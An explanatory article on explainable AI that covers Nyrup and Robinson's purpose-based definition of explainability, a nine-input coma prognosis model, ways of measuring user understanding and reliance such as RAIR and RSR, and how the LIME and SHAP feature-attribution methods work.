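# Making AI outputs understandable: explanations, simpler models and user training

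## What makes an AI output understandable, and three ways to achieve it

Most AI systems in use today are trained models. A model is a mathematical function that takes numbers describing a case and combines them with a fixed set of other numbers, called parameters, to produce a result. A computer sets these parameters during training, adjusting them until the results fit many examples well. The result for a new case is the model's output, which may be the probability that a borrower will default, a label on an X-ray or a paragraph of text. Doctors, loan officers and judges act on such outputs, often without any way to tell why the model produced them or whether they are wrong. Researchers in the field of explainable AI, or XAI, try to give them a way to find out.

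AI outputs became harder to understand as models grew. MYCIN, a program that researchers built in the early 1970s to diagnose blood infections, ran on handwritten rules, so it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. According to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), explaining an AI system for a long time meant roughly this kind of thing, showing the rules or the branches of a decision tree. This approach doesn't work for deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of parameters. A large network can take thousands of inputs, and the same change to one input may raise the output in one case and lower it in another, depending on the other inputs, so no short rule describes the network's behavior. Such networks are called "black boxes", which is a little misleading because engineers can usually print every parameter. But the largest models have many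 billions of parameters, and nobody can follow the calculation.

An explanation can be local or global. A local explanation covers one output, such as why a model refused a particular applicant. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across many inputs, such as how income generally affects its decisions. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, match the two to different people. Doctors and bankers who use a model, and the patients and customers it affects, mostly care about the individual case. Developers and auditors need to know how the model behaves overall. These groups also have different knowledge. Doctors know a lot about disease but little about neural networks, developers are the opposite, and patients may know little about either.

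Governments and professional bodies began to ask for explainability before anyone had agreed what it was. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines contained some principle of transparency, the most common kind of principle. In 2018 a House of Lords committee went further, calling it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Researchers meanwhile used the word in several ways. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reserves "explainability" for accounts aimed at ordinary people and "interpretability" for the more technical work of scientists. *GFGE* (2026) defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account, and interpretability as the degree to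 which an observer can get meaning out of one. Dhar and colleagues point out that many papers treat the words as synonyms.

### Explainable to whom, and for what

Nyrup and Robinson proposed a definition that could cover all these uses. A model, or one of its outputs, is explainable to the extent that an explainer can give an audience the information it needs to make the inferences its purpose requires. The explainer may be a person, a person with a software tool, or a program that generates explanations. The audience is whoever has to use the information, with whatever they already know. The purpose is what that audience should be able to do, such as treat a patient, contest a refusal or find a bug, and the inferences are the reasoning steps they need to do it. Under this definition, nobody can say how explainable a model is without first naming an audience and a purpose.

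The idea comes from the philosophy of science. If you ask why a cheetah can run at 120 km/h, a physiologist will describe its muscles, an ecologist the fast prey it hunts and an evolutionary biologist its ancestry. All of them are right, and the best answer depends on who asked and why. The same was true at a hospital that built a model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians wanted to know which data the model used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions they had designed it to support. They had no interest in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause.

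The people who receive an explanation do not necessarily choose its purpose. Earlier accounts of explainability started from what users want to know, whereas Nyrup and Robinson start from what the people discussing the system think its users ought to be able to do. A lender might be satisfied if rejected applicants learn what to change before they apply again, while a consumer advocate might want those applicants to be able to spot discrimination. Both can call for "explainability" but have different information in mind. The definition does not settle who is right, but it makes clear that they disagree about what a lender owes its customers, which better explanation software will not resolve.

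A person can know many facts about a system and still not understand it if they cannot draw conclusions from those facts. Suppose someone has learned from a textbook that a hard disk stores programs, that most computers need stored programs to run, and that heat can damage components. If their computer stops working and they cannot get from these facts to "the disk may have broken" or "we should find out what is overheating", few people would say that they understand computers. How much a person must be able to conclude again depends on the purpose. In another of Nyrup and Robinson's examples, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh. When it breaks, he says that he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there, since he thinks she could repair it.

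Philosophers call this sort of understanding pragmatic. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, describes it as an ability to do something, and distinguishes it from grasping a correct explanation and from grasping how the parts of a subject fit together. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) takes up the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's view that understanding something means having a working mental model of it. A person can apply such a model to new cases, so one way to test their understanding is to show them a new or altered input and see whether they can predict the output. Researchers call this simulatability, which *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) explains as how easily a person can predict an AI model's outputs for new inputs from its earlier outputs.

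*See What I Mean?* (2025) shows the difference with two messages to a loan applicant. The first, "Model output reflects input patterns", is true of every model, so the applicant can conclude nothing from it. The second says that their income is $5,000 below the threshold and that an income of $50,000 would get the loan approved, which lets them work out what would happen in a case that has not yet occurred. The applicant may still misread the second message. As *GFGE* cautions, giving an explanation does not guarantee that the recipient understands it correctly, so somebody has to check.

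### Five obstacles

Nyrup and Robinson list five reasons why an audience may fail to reach the conclusions it needs. The simplest is secrecy, where the explainer has the information but will not or is not allowed to share it, perhaps to protect a trade secret. Another is limited technical literacy, where the audience receives the information but does not know the vocabulary, for example what it means to optimise a model for a goal. A third is complexity, where the audience knows every term but cannot reason about so many inputs and interactions in the time available. It then cannot trace an output back to its inputs or guess which way the output would move if one of them changed.

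Semantic mapping and domain knowledge are harder to tell apart, because both concern the link between the model and the world outside it. As a toy example, suppose that engineers have trained a model to predict traffic jams from a city's camera images. They extract its rule for one junction, J58: more activity in a certain set of pixels means a higher chance of a jam at J58. Nothing is secret, the vocabulary is easy and the rule is very simple, but what anyone can conclude from it still depends on where those pixels are.

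The inputs that the model's rule uses might be scattered across the pictures from several cameras and match nothing people have a concept for, such as a road or a lane. The engineers could then compute the output by hand without knowing why the rule works. The model lacks a semantic mapping, a translation of its contents into terms the audience already uses.

The pixels might instead show the turn-off onto R15, a main road that leads to J58. Now the rule makes sense, since cars that take the turn-off will reach the junction a little later. The engineers can also go beyond the rule and ask whether it will stay reliable if roadworks divert the traffic on R15 around J58. (Probably not.)

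Or they might show a car park in a different part of the city. The translation is perfect, because everybody knows what a car park is, but nobody can say why activity there should come before a jam at J58. The link may be causal or an accident of the training data, and the engineers would want to know which before they relied on it. They lack domain knowledge, in this case of how traffic moves through the city.

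### Three remedies

There are three ways to overcome these obstacles. The explainer can give more information, the developers can make the system simpler, or someone can make the audience better at drawing conclusions. Nyrup and Robinson warn against assuming that more information is always the solution.

Explanation addresses secrecy directly, and people often try it first against the other obstacles too. It is usually post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces the explanation after the output, without changing the model. A common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one output. This partly gets around complexity, since a loan officer can read ten scores but not a million parameters. Language models can also produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text written before or with the answer. In all these cases, the explanation is separate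 from the calculation and may not match it. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually caused the output. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, and an explanation can be very plausible without being faithful at all. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* adds that several satisfactory explanations may exist for the same input and output, and that some methods give a different one after a minor change to the input.

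One way to make AI outputs understandable is to simplify the system itself. An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few weighted inputs. It needs no separate explanation, which might misrepresent how the model works. Similarly, developers can repair a poor semantic mapping by building the system around concepts that its users have. For example, pathology software can identify glands in a tissue image instead of only pointing to regions of it. Critics of blanket demands for explainability have worried that simpler models would be less accurate and that patients' health would suffer as a result, and some hold that thorough testing can replace explanation. Other researchers doubt that simpler models have to be less accurate.

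Gaps in technical literacy and domain knowledge lie in the audience, so the natural remedy is teaching. One form is onboarding, the training users get before they start working with an AI system. Cognitive forcing is an interface design that makes users think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. It gets them to use the knowledge they already have rather than teaching them more. Plain information can also help, and a short account of what machine learning can and can't do may be all a non-specialist needs. But teaching requires that somebody has the knowledge. In the car-park case nobody does, so disclosure, simplification and training won't help the engineers until someone studies the traffic.

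The practical purpose of making AI outputs understandable is to help people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. A remedy that only makes people trust the system more will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. Users need better calibration, which means that their confidence more closely matches how often they are right.

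### A coma model with nine inputs

Nyrup and Robinson try out their definition on a real medical model, and a simple one. Song, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Prognostication of chronic disorders of consciousness using brain functional networks*, built it to predict whether patients who had lost consciousness after a brain injury would recover it within about a year. A forecast of no recovery can lead to the withdrawal of life support. The model is a weighted sum:

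predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉

Each x is an input, and each b is a number fixed in training. Four of the inputs come from the patient's file: age, how long the condition has lasted, and two indicators that together record whether the cause was trauma, stroke or lack of oxygen. The other five come from a functional MRI scan, which tracks brain activity. Three of these measure how closely a region's connections resemble the pattern in healthy people, and two measure how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together. The output estimates the patient's later score on a standard scale of consciousness with a maximum of 23. An estimate of 13.9 or more counts as a prediction of recovery.

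Song and colleagues trained the model on 63 patients at a Beijing hospital. They tested it on 25 other patients from that hospital, whose scans came from a different machine, and on 24 from a hospital in Guangzhou. It classified 88% correctly in each group. In the Beijing test group, it identified seven of the eight patients who were diagnosed as vegetative and later recovered. Both test groups are small, though, and the 88% is weaker evidence in Guangzhou. About half of the Beijing patients recovered, but only six of the 24 in Guangzhou did, so always predicting "no recovery" there would have been right 75% of the time.

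Song and colleagues had good grounds for calling their model interpretable, because it is a short sum of inputs that neuroscientists already have names for. The most informative input is the connection between a region of the default mode network, which is involved in inward thought, and a region of the executive control network, which supports active exploration of the outside world. In healthy people, activity in these two regions moves in opposite directions. The model gives the connection a negative weight, so opposed activity raises the predicted score, which agrees with earlier studies of patients who recovered.

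That is explainable enough for a neuroscientist who wants to build on the study. They can read off the correlations in the model, compare them with other findings and look for conflicts. Fitting existing concepts too neatly could even be a drawback in research, where machine learning is often used to find unexpected correlations.

Now suppose a physician must decide whether to use the model at another hospital, with a different mix of patients, and cannot test it there first. The physician needs to know whether the same correlations hold in the new population, which the formula does not show. Activity in the default mode network varies with childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants, inflammation and long-term meditation, among other things. Nobody knows how far these influences persist after a severe brain injury. If they are more common at the new hospital, the predictions could fail,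 perhaps only for some groups of patients while the overall accuracy still looked fine.

The problem may already be visible in the original data. When the model predicted recovery, it was right 91% of the time in the Beijing test group but 67% of the time in Guangzhou (six of nine patients). Part of the gap arises because false alarms make up a larger share of positive predictions where recovery is rarer. But the patients also differed, since two thirds of the Guangzhou group had suffered a lack of oxygen and none had had a stroke. Song and colleagues called for a much larger validation and for calibration between sites.

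A doctor at the bedside has yet another purpose, which is to weigh the prediction against other tests. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme that goes along with recovery. One patient has a model score of 18 and a negative blood test, another has 13 and a positive one. Who should get the therapy first? It depends on how the two kinds of evidence are related. If they are independent, the doctor can combine them by multiplication:

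odds after both results = odds before × weight of the model's result × weight of the blood result

The weight of a result is how many times more often it occurs in patients who recover than in patients who do not. If the brain activity in the scan produces the enzyme, combining the weights of the two results counts much of the same evidence twice. The doctor needs knowledge of biology that the nine weights do not provide to tell whether this is so, and hospitals cannot measure the overlap between every possible pair of tests. The scores are also rough. In the Beijing test group, they accounted for only about a third of the variation in patients' later scores, so a five-point gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Part of the skill of weighing such results comes only with practice, which is why one hospital had specially trained nurses interpret its sepsis model for the doctors.

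The model is therefore explainable enough for research but only partly explainable for deployment or bedside reasoning. A simpler formula would not help with either of those two uses, because the gap is mostly in domain knowledge. For the new hospital, neuroscientists do not yet have that knowledge.

### The astrology objection

Nyrup and Robinson raise the objection that if a good explanation only has to serve its purpose, anything might count as one. In their example, a model predicts that a patient will not come out of a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. The only purpose anyone has in mind is to let the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. An account of the influence of the stars would serve that purpose well, so it would be a good explanation by Nyrup and Robinson's own definition.

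Nyrup and Robinson accept that an astrological explanation could count as good if its only purpose were to give a patient's relatives a coherent story, but they argue that this does little harm. The purpose is rarely that narrow. Doctors normally want the relatives' story to be at least roughly true, and astrology fails that standard because the stars do not affect the patient's condition and the model has no input for them. They compare the word "big". A length of 260 picometres is big for an atom and tiny for most other things, but there is still a fact about what is big once the standard is clear. If someone insists that a coherent story is all the relatives need, one can answer that this is paternalistic and that medicine owes patients truthful information. That disagreement is about ethics, which is where Nyrup and Robinson think it belongs. They also leave room for the view that meaning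 might matter more than accuracy to a person who is dying.

The reply holds, but the definition doesn't include truth, so somebody has to write it into the purpose each time, and a company that mainly wants contented users has a reason not to. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) deals with this through a separate rule. How well someone has to understand a thing can vary with who they are, what the thing is and why they need to understand it, but their wishes don't change the facts. The relatives' horoscope is plausible but not faithful, and a definition based on purpose can distinguish plausibility from faithfulness only if accuracy is one of the purposes.

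### Explanation as interaction

In the 2022 definition, an explainer conveys information to an audience. In 2026 Aarhus University announced a revision in *New article by Rune Nyrup*. Nyrup and five co-authors wrote the revision, *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They now treat explanation as an interaction whose quality depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and circumstances, as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness.

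The revision draws on Activity Theory, a framework by the Soviet psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Alexei Leont'ev that human-computer interaction researchers adopted in the early 1990s. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (2020) had already applied it to AI. In that paper, explaining is an activity that both users and developers can start, using many kinds of tools. For instance, users of a vaguely worded automatic moderation system may work out their own explanations.

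Some practical experience supports making explanations interactive. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* looks back on a project in the XAI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The project's team began by showing static explanations next to the system's answers and found limited benefit, for example in teaching people to identify bird species. Many teams in the programme got better results when users could interact with the explanations. Because this is a retrospective by participants, it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

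The revision also joins XAI to AI literacy, the effort to teach people what AI systems are and how to use them sensibly. Researchers have often pursued the two separately, although both aim at informed use. Nyrup and co-authors discuss three cases, which cover feature attribution, interface design and classroom teaching. Issa and Romeike (2026) also connect the two fields, starting from computing education. They define understandability as a user's ability to form an accurate mental model of a system's behaviour, data use and limitations, with the help of explanations suited to teaching. This approach develops the audience's abilities along with the explanation, whereas designers of XAI tools often take those abilities as given. According to Aarhus University's *CCTD researchers contribute to national initiative on children's understanding of AI*, 73% of Danish children already use AI tools,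 and many of them lack a deeper understanding of the technology.

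## How understanding is measured

Researchers test whether someone understands an AI system by giving them a task and seeing how well they do, but they have not agreed on which task to use. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies in which people judged AI-generated explanations. They say the field has several definitions of each thing worth measuring and little guidance on which matter most. The choice of measure affects the result, because someone can predict a model's outputs without knowing when they are wrong, or trust a model completely without being able to predict its outputs.

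### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability tests take two forms. In a forward test, participants predict the model's output for a new case. In a counterfactual test, they see a case and its output, then predict what would happen if one of the inputs changed. Suppose a model approves loans for anyone who earns at least $50,000 and has missed fewer than two payments. In a forward test, participants might predict the decision for an applicant who earns $55,000 and has missed three payments. In a counterfactual test, they would be told that the model rejected this applicant, then predict whether it would approve the loan if the applicant had missed only one payment. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment by Lage and colleagues that used both forms.

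People can do well on a forward test without having learned anything about the model. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed participants 24 pictures of meals, told them the true fat content of each, and asked whether an AI would classify it as above a certain level. The simulated AI was correct for 75% of the meals, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always expected it to be correct would have scored 75%. Counterfactual questions are harder to answer this way, but common sense still helps, since most people would guess that a higher income makes loan approval more likely. A good test therefore needs cases where the model does something people would not expect.

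Neither form tests whether people can tell if an output is right. A physician with a calculator can predict the coma model's output exactly without knowing whether to believe it.

### Spotting errors and judging confidence

Error detection tests this directly. Participants see a case and the model's output, and say whether the output is wrong. Researchers have to count false alarms as well as the errors people catch, because a person who rejects everything catches every error. Even then, a radiologist may do well because she knows a lot about X-rays, not because she understands the model. (Predicting where a model will fail is closer to understanding it, and is also a way to judge whether training has worked.)

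A poor score on error detection may be due to the model's errors rather than the explanation, because some errors are impossible to spot. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which don't. If all of a model's errors were random, users would do best to always follow it if it were more accurate than they are on average, and never follow it if it were less accurate. No explanation could improve on that policy.

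In a calibration test, people rate how sure they are of each decision. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of the decisions they are 80% sure of will be correct. But someone who is 70% sure of every decision and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and still can't tell which decisions to check. Someone who is 90% sure of half their decisions and 50% sure of the rest, and is right at those rates, is equally well calibrated and much more useful to work with.

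### Two rates of reliance

Patients and borrowers mostly care whether the final decision is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 of them. But accuracy doesn't distinguish between different ways of being right. A doctor who makes a correct diagnosis after seeing an AI's suggestion may have learned it from the AI, known it already, or rejected a wrong suggestion.

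Schemmer and colleagues separate these by asking for a decision before the advice and again after it. They leave out the cases where the AI agrees with the user's first answer, since nobody can tell whether a user who sticks to that answer is relying on the AI. For the rest they define two rates:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switches to the right answer ÷ cases the user first got wrong and the AI got right

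relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user keeps the right answer ÷ cases the user first got right and the AI got wrong

A low RAIR means underreliance and a low RSR means overreliance. A user who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

For example, take 100 yes-or-no cases. The user and the AI are both right at first in 50 of them, only the AI is right in 30, only the user in 10, and neither in 10. Assume that users never change an answer the AI agrees with. Then

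correct final decisions = 50 + 30 × RAIR + 10 × RSR

With a RAIR of 0.80 and an RSR of 0.40, the user makes 50 + 24 + 4 = 78 correct decisions. If a new explanation makes the AI more persuasive and the rates become 0.90 and 0.20, the total rises to 50 + 27 + 2 = 79, even though the user now gives up a right answer for a wrong one in eight cases instead of six. Accuracy rises because there are three times as many cases where only the AI is right as cases where only the user is right, so the small gain in RAIR outweighs the larger drop in RSR.

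The user would have got 60 right alone, so the AI helps a lot. But the AI alone would have got 80, so both versions of the team do worse than a user who accepts all the AI's answers. With a RAIR of 0.90, the user would need an RSR above 0.30 to beat the AI. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so by their definition reliance is not appropriate in either version.

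A result of 79 is better than 78 if all mistakes are equally serious. But the user would have got the two extra cases of overreliance right without the AI, and Schemmer and colleagues think that this matters ethically. Such overreliance could harm a patient, for example, if a doctor abandoned a correct cancer diagnosis because of an AI's advice.

One experiment measured both rates in 199 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone got the AI's advice, and half also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. RAIR was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations therefore seem to have reduced underreliance without much harm, but participants still did no better with the AI than alone. The AI was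 86% accurate in general, but only 50% accurate in the experiment because the researchers had picked equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. People who see fewer mistakes may behave differently.

Other experiments come closer to the trade-off in the 100 cases. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with similar examples gave a RAIR 0.3% to 32.9% higher than scores for each input, and an RSR 1.0% to 24.6% lower than no explanation. These ranges are very wide, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

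*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests whether explanations improve people's judgement or only make them agree with the AI more. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single recommendation and by 3.8 when it split its advice by type of data. But they increased agreement by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong, and people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. Better judgement should have led people to follow right advice more and wrong advice less. When an AI is usually right, people can improve their score just by agreeing with it more.

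### Feeling informed and being informed

Asking people whether they trust or understand a system is much easier than testing them, but their answers are a poor guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In the hotel experiment, average trust was almost the same with and without highlighting (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), even though people with highlighting switched to the AI's correct answers more often.

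Buçinca and colleagues found that participants' ratings can favour the explanation that is worse for catching the AI's errors. They compared two kinds of explanation for the meals. One showed four similar meals and left participants to work out the pattern, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Participants who had to predict the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar meals more. Another group did the realistic task of judging the fat content themselves with the AI's help. They preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw similar meals.

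According to the researchers, the tasks differ because predicting an AI forces people to pay attention to it. In ordinary work, people can skip the explanation, and they often do because thinking takes effort. This is a good reason not to rely on simulatability instead of testing real decisions. The experiments covered only one topic and one simulated AI, so they show that the two kinds of test can give different results, but not how often this happens.

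Xuan and colleagues looked at what people think an explanation tells them. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them predictions of whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease. The predictions came from two models simple enough to explain with perfect faithfulness, so any misunderstanding would be the reader's. Each participant saw four explanations:

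- a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changed as two inputs varied
- a sentence describing a change that would have led to a low-risk prediction
- the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it showed to be true or false and one that it did not. For instance, the bar chart shows whether glucose is the most important input, but not whether a higher BMI raises the predicted risk, because the bars show how much an input matters, not the direction of its effect. The right answer to the second kind of statement was always "cannot infer from the explanation".

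On statements that the explanation settled, 85% of participants were right with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the full model. Participants did far worse on statements that the explanation didn't settle. They did best with the sentence, but only 39% of them realised that they couldn't tell, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. People who wrongly thought they could tell were also more confident than people who knew they couldn't, and the difference was clear for the bar chart and the full model.

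Participants rated the map and the bar chart as the easiest to understand. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also more misleading. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because people also read too much into the full model, which was hard to understand, and only the sentence had a clear advantage over the rest. The experiment does show that an explanation can be faithful, easy to read and correctly understood, and still leave people confident about something it did not include. A test limited to the contents of an explanation would not detect this.

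### How study design changes the result

Researchers can also get different results from the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies counted every wrong output that a user ends up agreeing with as overreliance, including those where the user had made the same mistake beforehand. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves those cases out. The remaining two asked whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the user, and classified every combination of first answer, advice and final answer accordingly. Here are the 100 cases again, with several of the measures in use:

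| Measure | RAIR 0.80, RSR 0.40 | RAIR 0.90, RSR 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 78% | 79% |
| Final decisions that match the AI | 90% | 95% |
| Switches to the AI after disagreeing with it | 75% | 87.5% |
| Overreliance, among all wrong outputs | 80% | 90% |
| Overreliance, only where the user was first right | 60% | 80% |
| Underreliance, among all right outputs | 7.5% | 3.75% |
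| Underreliance, only where the user was first wrong | 20% | 10% |

An overreliance rate of 80% may describe quite different user behavior in two papers. Agreement and switching rates are even less informative alone, because they rise whether people accept more good advice or more bad advice.

Researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR only if users commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and 20 of the 22 studies used this kind of procedure. But Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide for themselves first. The procedure may therefore make people more careful than they would be at work, where the AI's answer may already be on the screen.

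Most participants were not people who would use such systems. In 20 of the 22 studies, they were lay users or crowd workers, who are paid to do short online tasks. Seven studies used a simulated AI. The healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded studies that used simulated AI or participants without relevant knowledge, so the studies it covers are more realistic.

Most experiments also don't measure how people change as they use a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) examined 274 trials in which people used an algorithm's advice more than once. Only 51 looked at whether the advice's effect changed with use or lasted after the advice stopped. Over time, people may come to accept all the advice, start ignoring a system that raises too many false alarms, or learn when to believe it.

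Wang and Baiocchi define four effects of gaining or losing access to an AI. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that after some months people who have never had the AI make 70% of decisions correctly. People who get it for the first time that day score 74%, people who have had it throughout score 71%, and people who had it until the day before score 66%. The immediate effect is then +4 points, and a short trial would find only this effect. The habituation effect, the difference between long-time and first-time users, is −3. These add up to the global effect of +1, which is what a hospital would gain from using the AI all the time. The skilling effect, the difference between people who have just lost the AI and those who never had it, is −4.

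A common design randomly gives each person the AI's advice in some cases and not in others. Someone who gets advice half the time builds up only about half the habit that constant use would produce. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for three simple models of behaviour. The figures here are for an AI that is right 80% of the time, a long trial with advice in half the cases, and the strongest influence of past use in their simulations. If people increasingly accept whatever the AI recommends, the trial underestimates the gain in accuracy from constant use by 6 percentage points. (As in the 100 cases, accuracy rises here along with overreliance.) If they instead learn which advice to trust, the trial underestimates the gain by 10 points. If they gradually start to ignore the AI after it makes mistakes, the trial overestimates the gain by about 1 point. Real people are surely messier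 than these models, but the direction of the error depends on how they adapt, so researchers can't correct for it without measuring how people's use of the advice changes.

Wang and Baiocchi's solution is a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. Researchers can compare all four groups on the same day, but each comparison uses only part of the sample. When Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who increasingly accept everything the AI suggests, their design estimated the global effect more accurately than the common design only in large trials. To do better, it needed about 175 participants if past use had a strong influence, 833 if the influence was half as strong and 3,678 if it was a quarter as strong. The median trial in their review had 89 participants.

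## Explaining a prediction with feature scores, heat maps and examples

Highlighted words like those in the hotel-review experiment usually come from post hoc methods. LIME and SHAP, the best known for text and tables, give each input feature a score. Grad-CAM draws a heat map over an image. Other methods show an example, either a similar case or an altered version of the same case that gets a different output.

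### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works on any model, because it only has to feed in cases and read the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it on the idea that even a very uneven surface looks roughly flat from close up. A weighted sum of a few inputs may therefore imitate a complicated model well near one particular case. Suppose a model has labelled an online post as atheist rather than Christian. LIME then takes five steps:

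1. Split the post into parts that a person would recognise, in this case words. (In a photo, the parts are patches of similar pixels.)
2. Make several thousand copies of the post and delete a random selection of words from each.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
5. Find the weighted sum of at most, say, ten words that comes closest to the recorded outputs.

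The closest sum is the one with the smallest total, over all copies, of

weight of the copy × (model's output − sum's output)²

The number attached to each word in that sum is its score.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a model like this and found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. The test posts had the same pattern, so the model classified 94% of them correctly, but it got only 57% right on a new set of atheist and Christian websites. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the test posts (89%) but better on the websites (69%). Choosing by test accuracy would therefore have favoured the model that did worse on the websites, but crowd workers who saw explanations of both models usually picked the better one.

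In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photos of wolves and huskies. Every wolf stood in snow, so the model learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its outputs, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the model at first, and three still did after LIME had highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The result is clear, but the test was easy because the flaw was simple and visible in the pictures. The experiment also didn't include a good model for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether explanations would have lowered trust in a sound model too.

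LIME can miss the reason for a prediction even when it works as intended. If a model labels photos "retro" because of their sepia tint, no set of patch scores can express that reason. The model's behavior may also be too uneven for a weighted sum to approximate, even near the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models that used at most ten words per document, where the right answer was known, and LIME found over 90% of those words. Nobody can do the same check on a large network. LIME also makes its altered copies of the input at random, so two runs can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME's procedure that users should not overlook.

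### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP borrows its scores from game theory. In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide what a group earns together among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the members and the prediction as the earnings. An input's score, its Shapley value, is

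φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs without input i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction when the model is given only the inputs in S. The last bracket is how much the prediction changes when input i is added. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

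As an example, take a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from two factors, old age and high lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The predicted risk is 10% with neither factor, 20% with age only, 30% with lactate only and 60% with both. For a patient who has both, there are two possible orders:

| Order | Age adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first, then lactate | 10 points | 40 points |
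| Lactate first, then age | 30 points | 20 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 points | 30 points |

The two scores add up to 50 points, the difference between 10% and 60%, but they don't show that the factors interact. If the separate effects simply added up, a patient with both factors would have a risk of 10 + 10 + 20 = 40%. The other 20 points arise only when the factors occur together, and the Shapley formula gives half of them to each. A different model, with a risk of 30% for age only and 40% for lactate only, would produce the same scores of 20 and 30 without any interaction. A doctor who sees only the scores can't tell which model is in use. If the same patient had normal lactate, the first model would output 20% and the second 30%. The lactate score of 30 points is therefore the true difference in the second model, but 10 points too low in the first.

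Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and if a model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's score doesn't fall. LIME's scores can lack the first and third properties. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if the copies are weighted correctly and the number of inputs isn't limited. They also report that SHAP agrees better with human intuition than earlier methods, though this is evidence about plausibility more than faithfulness.

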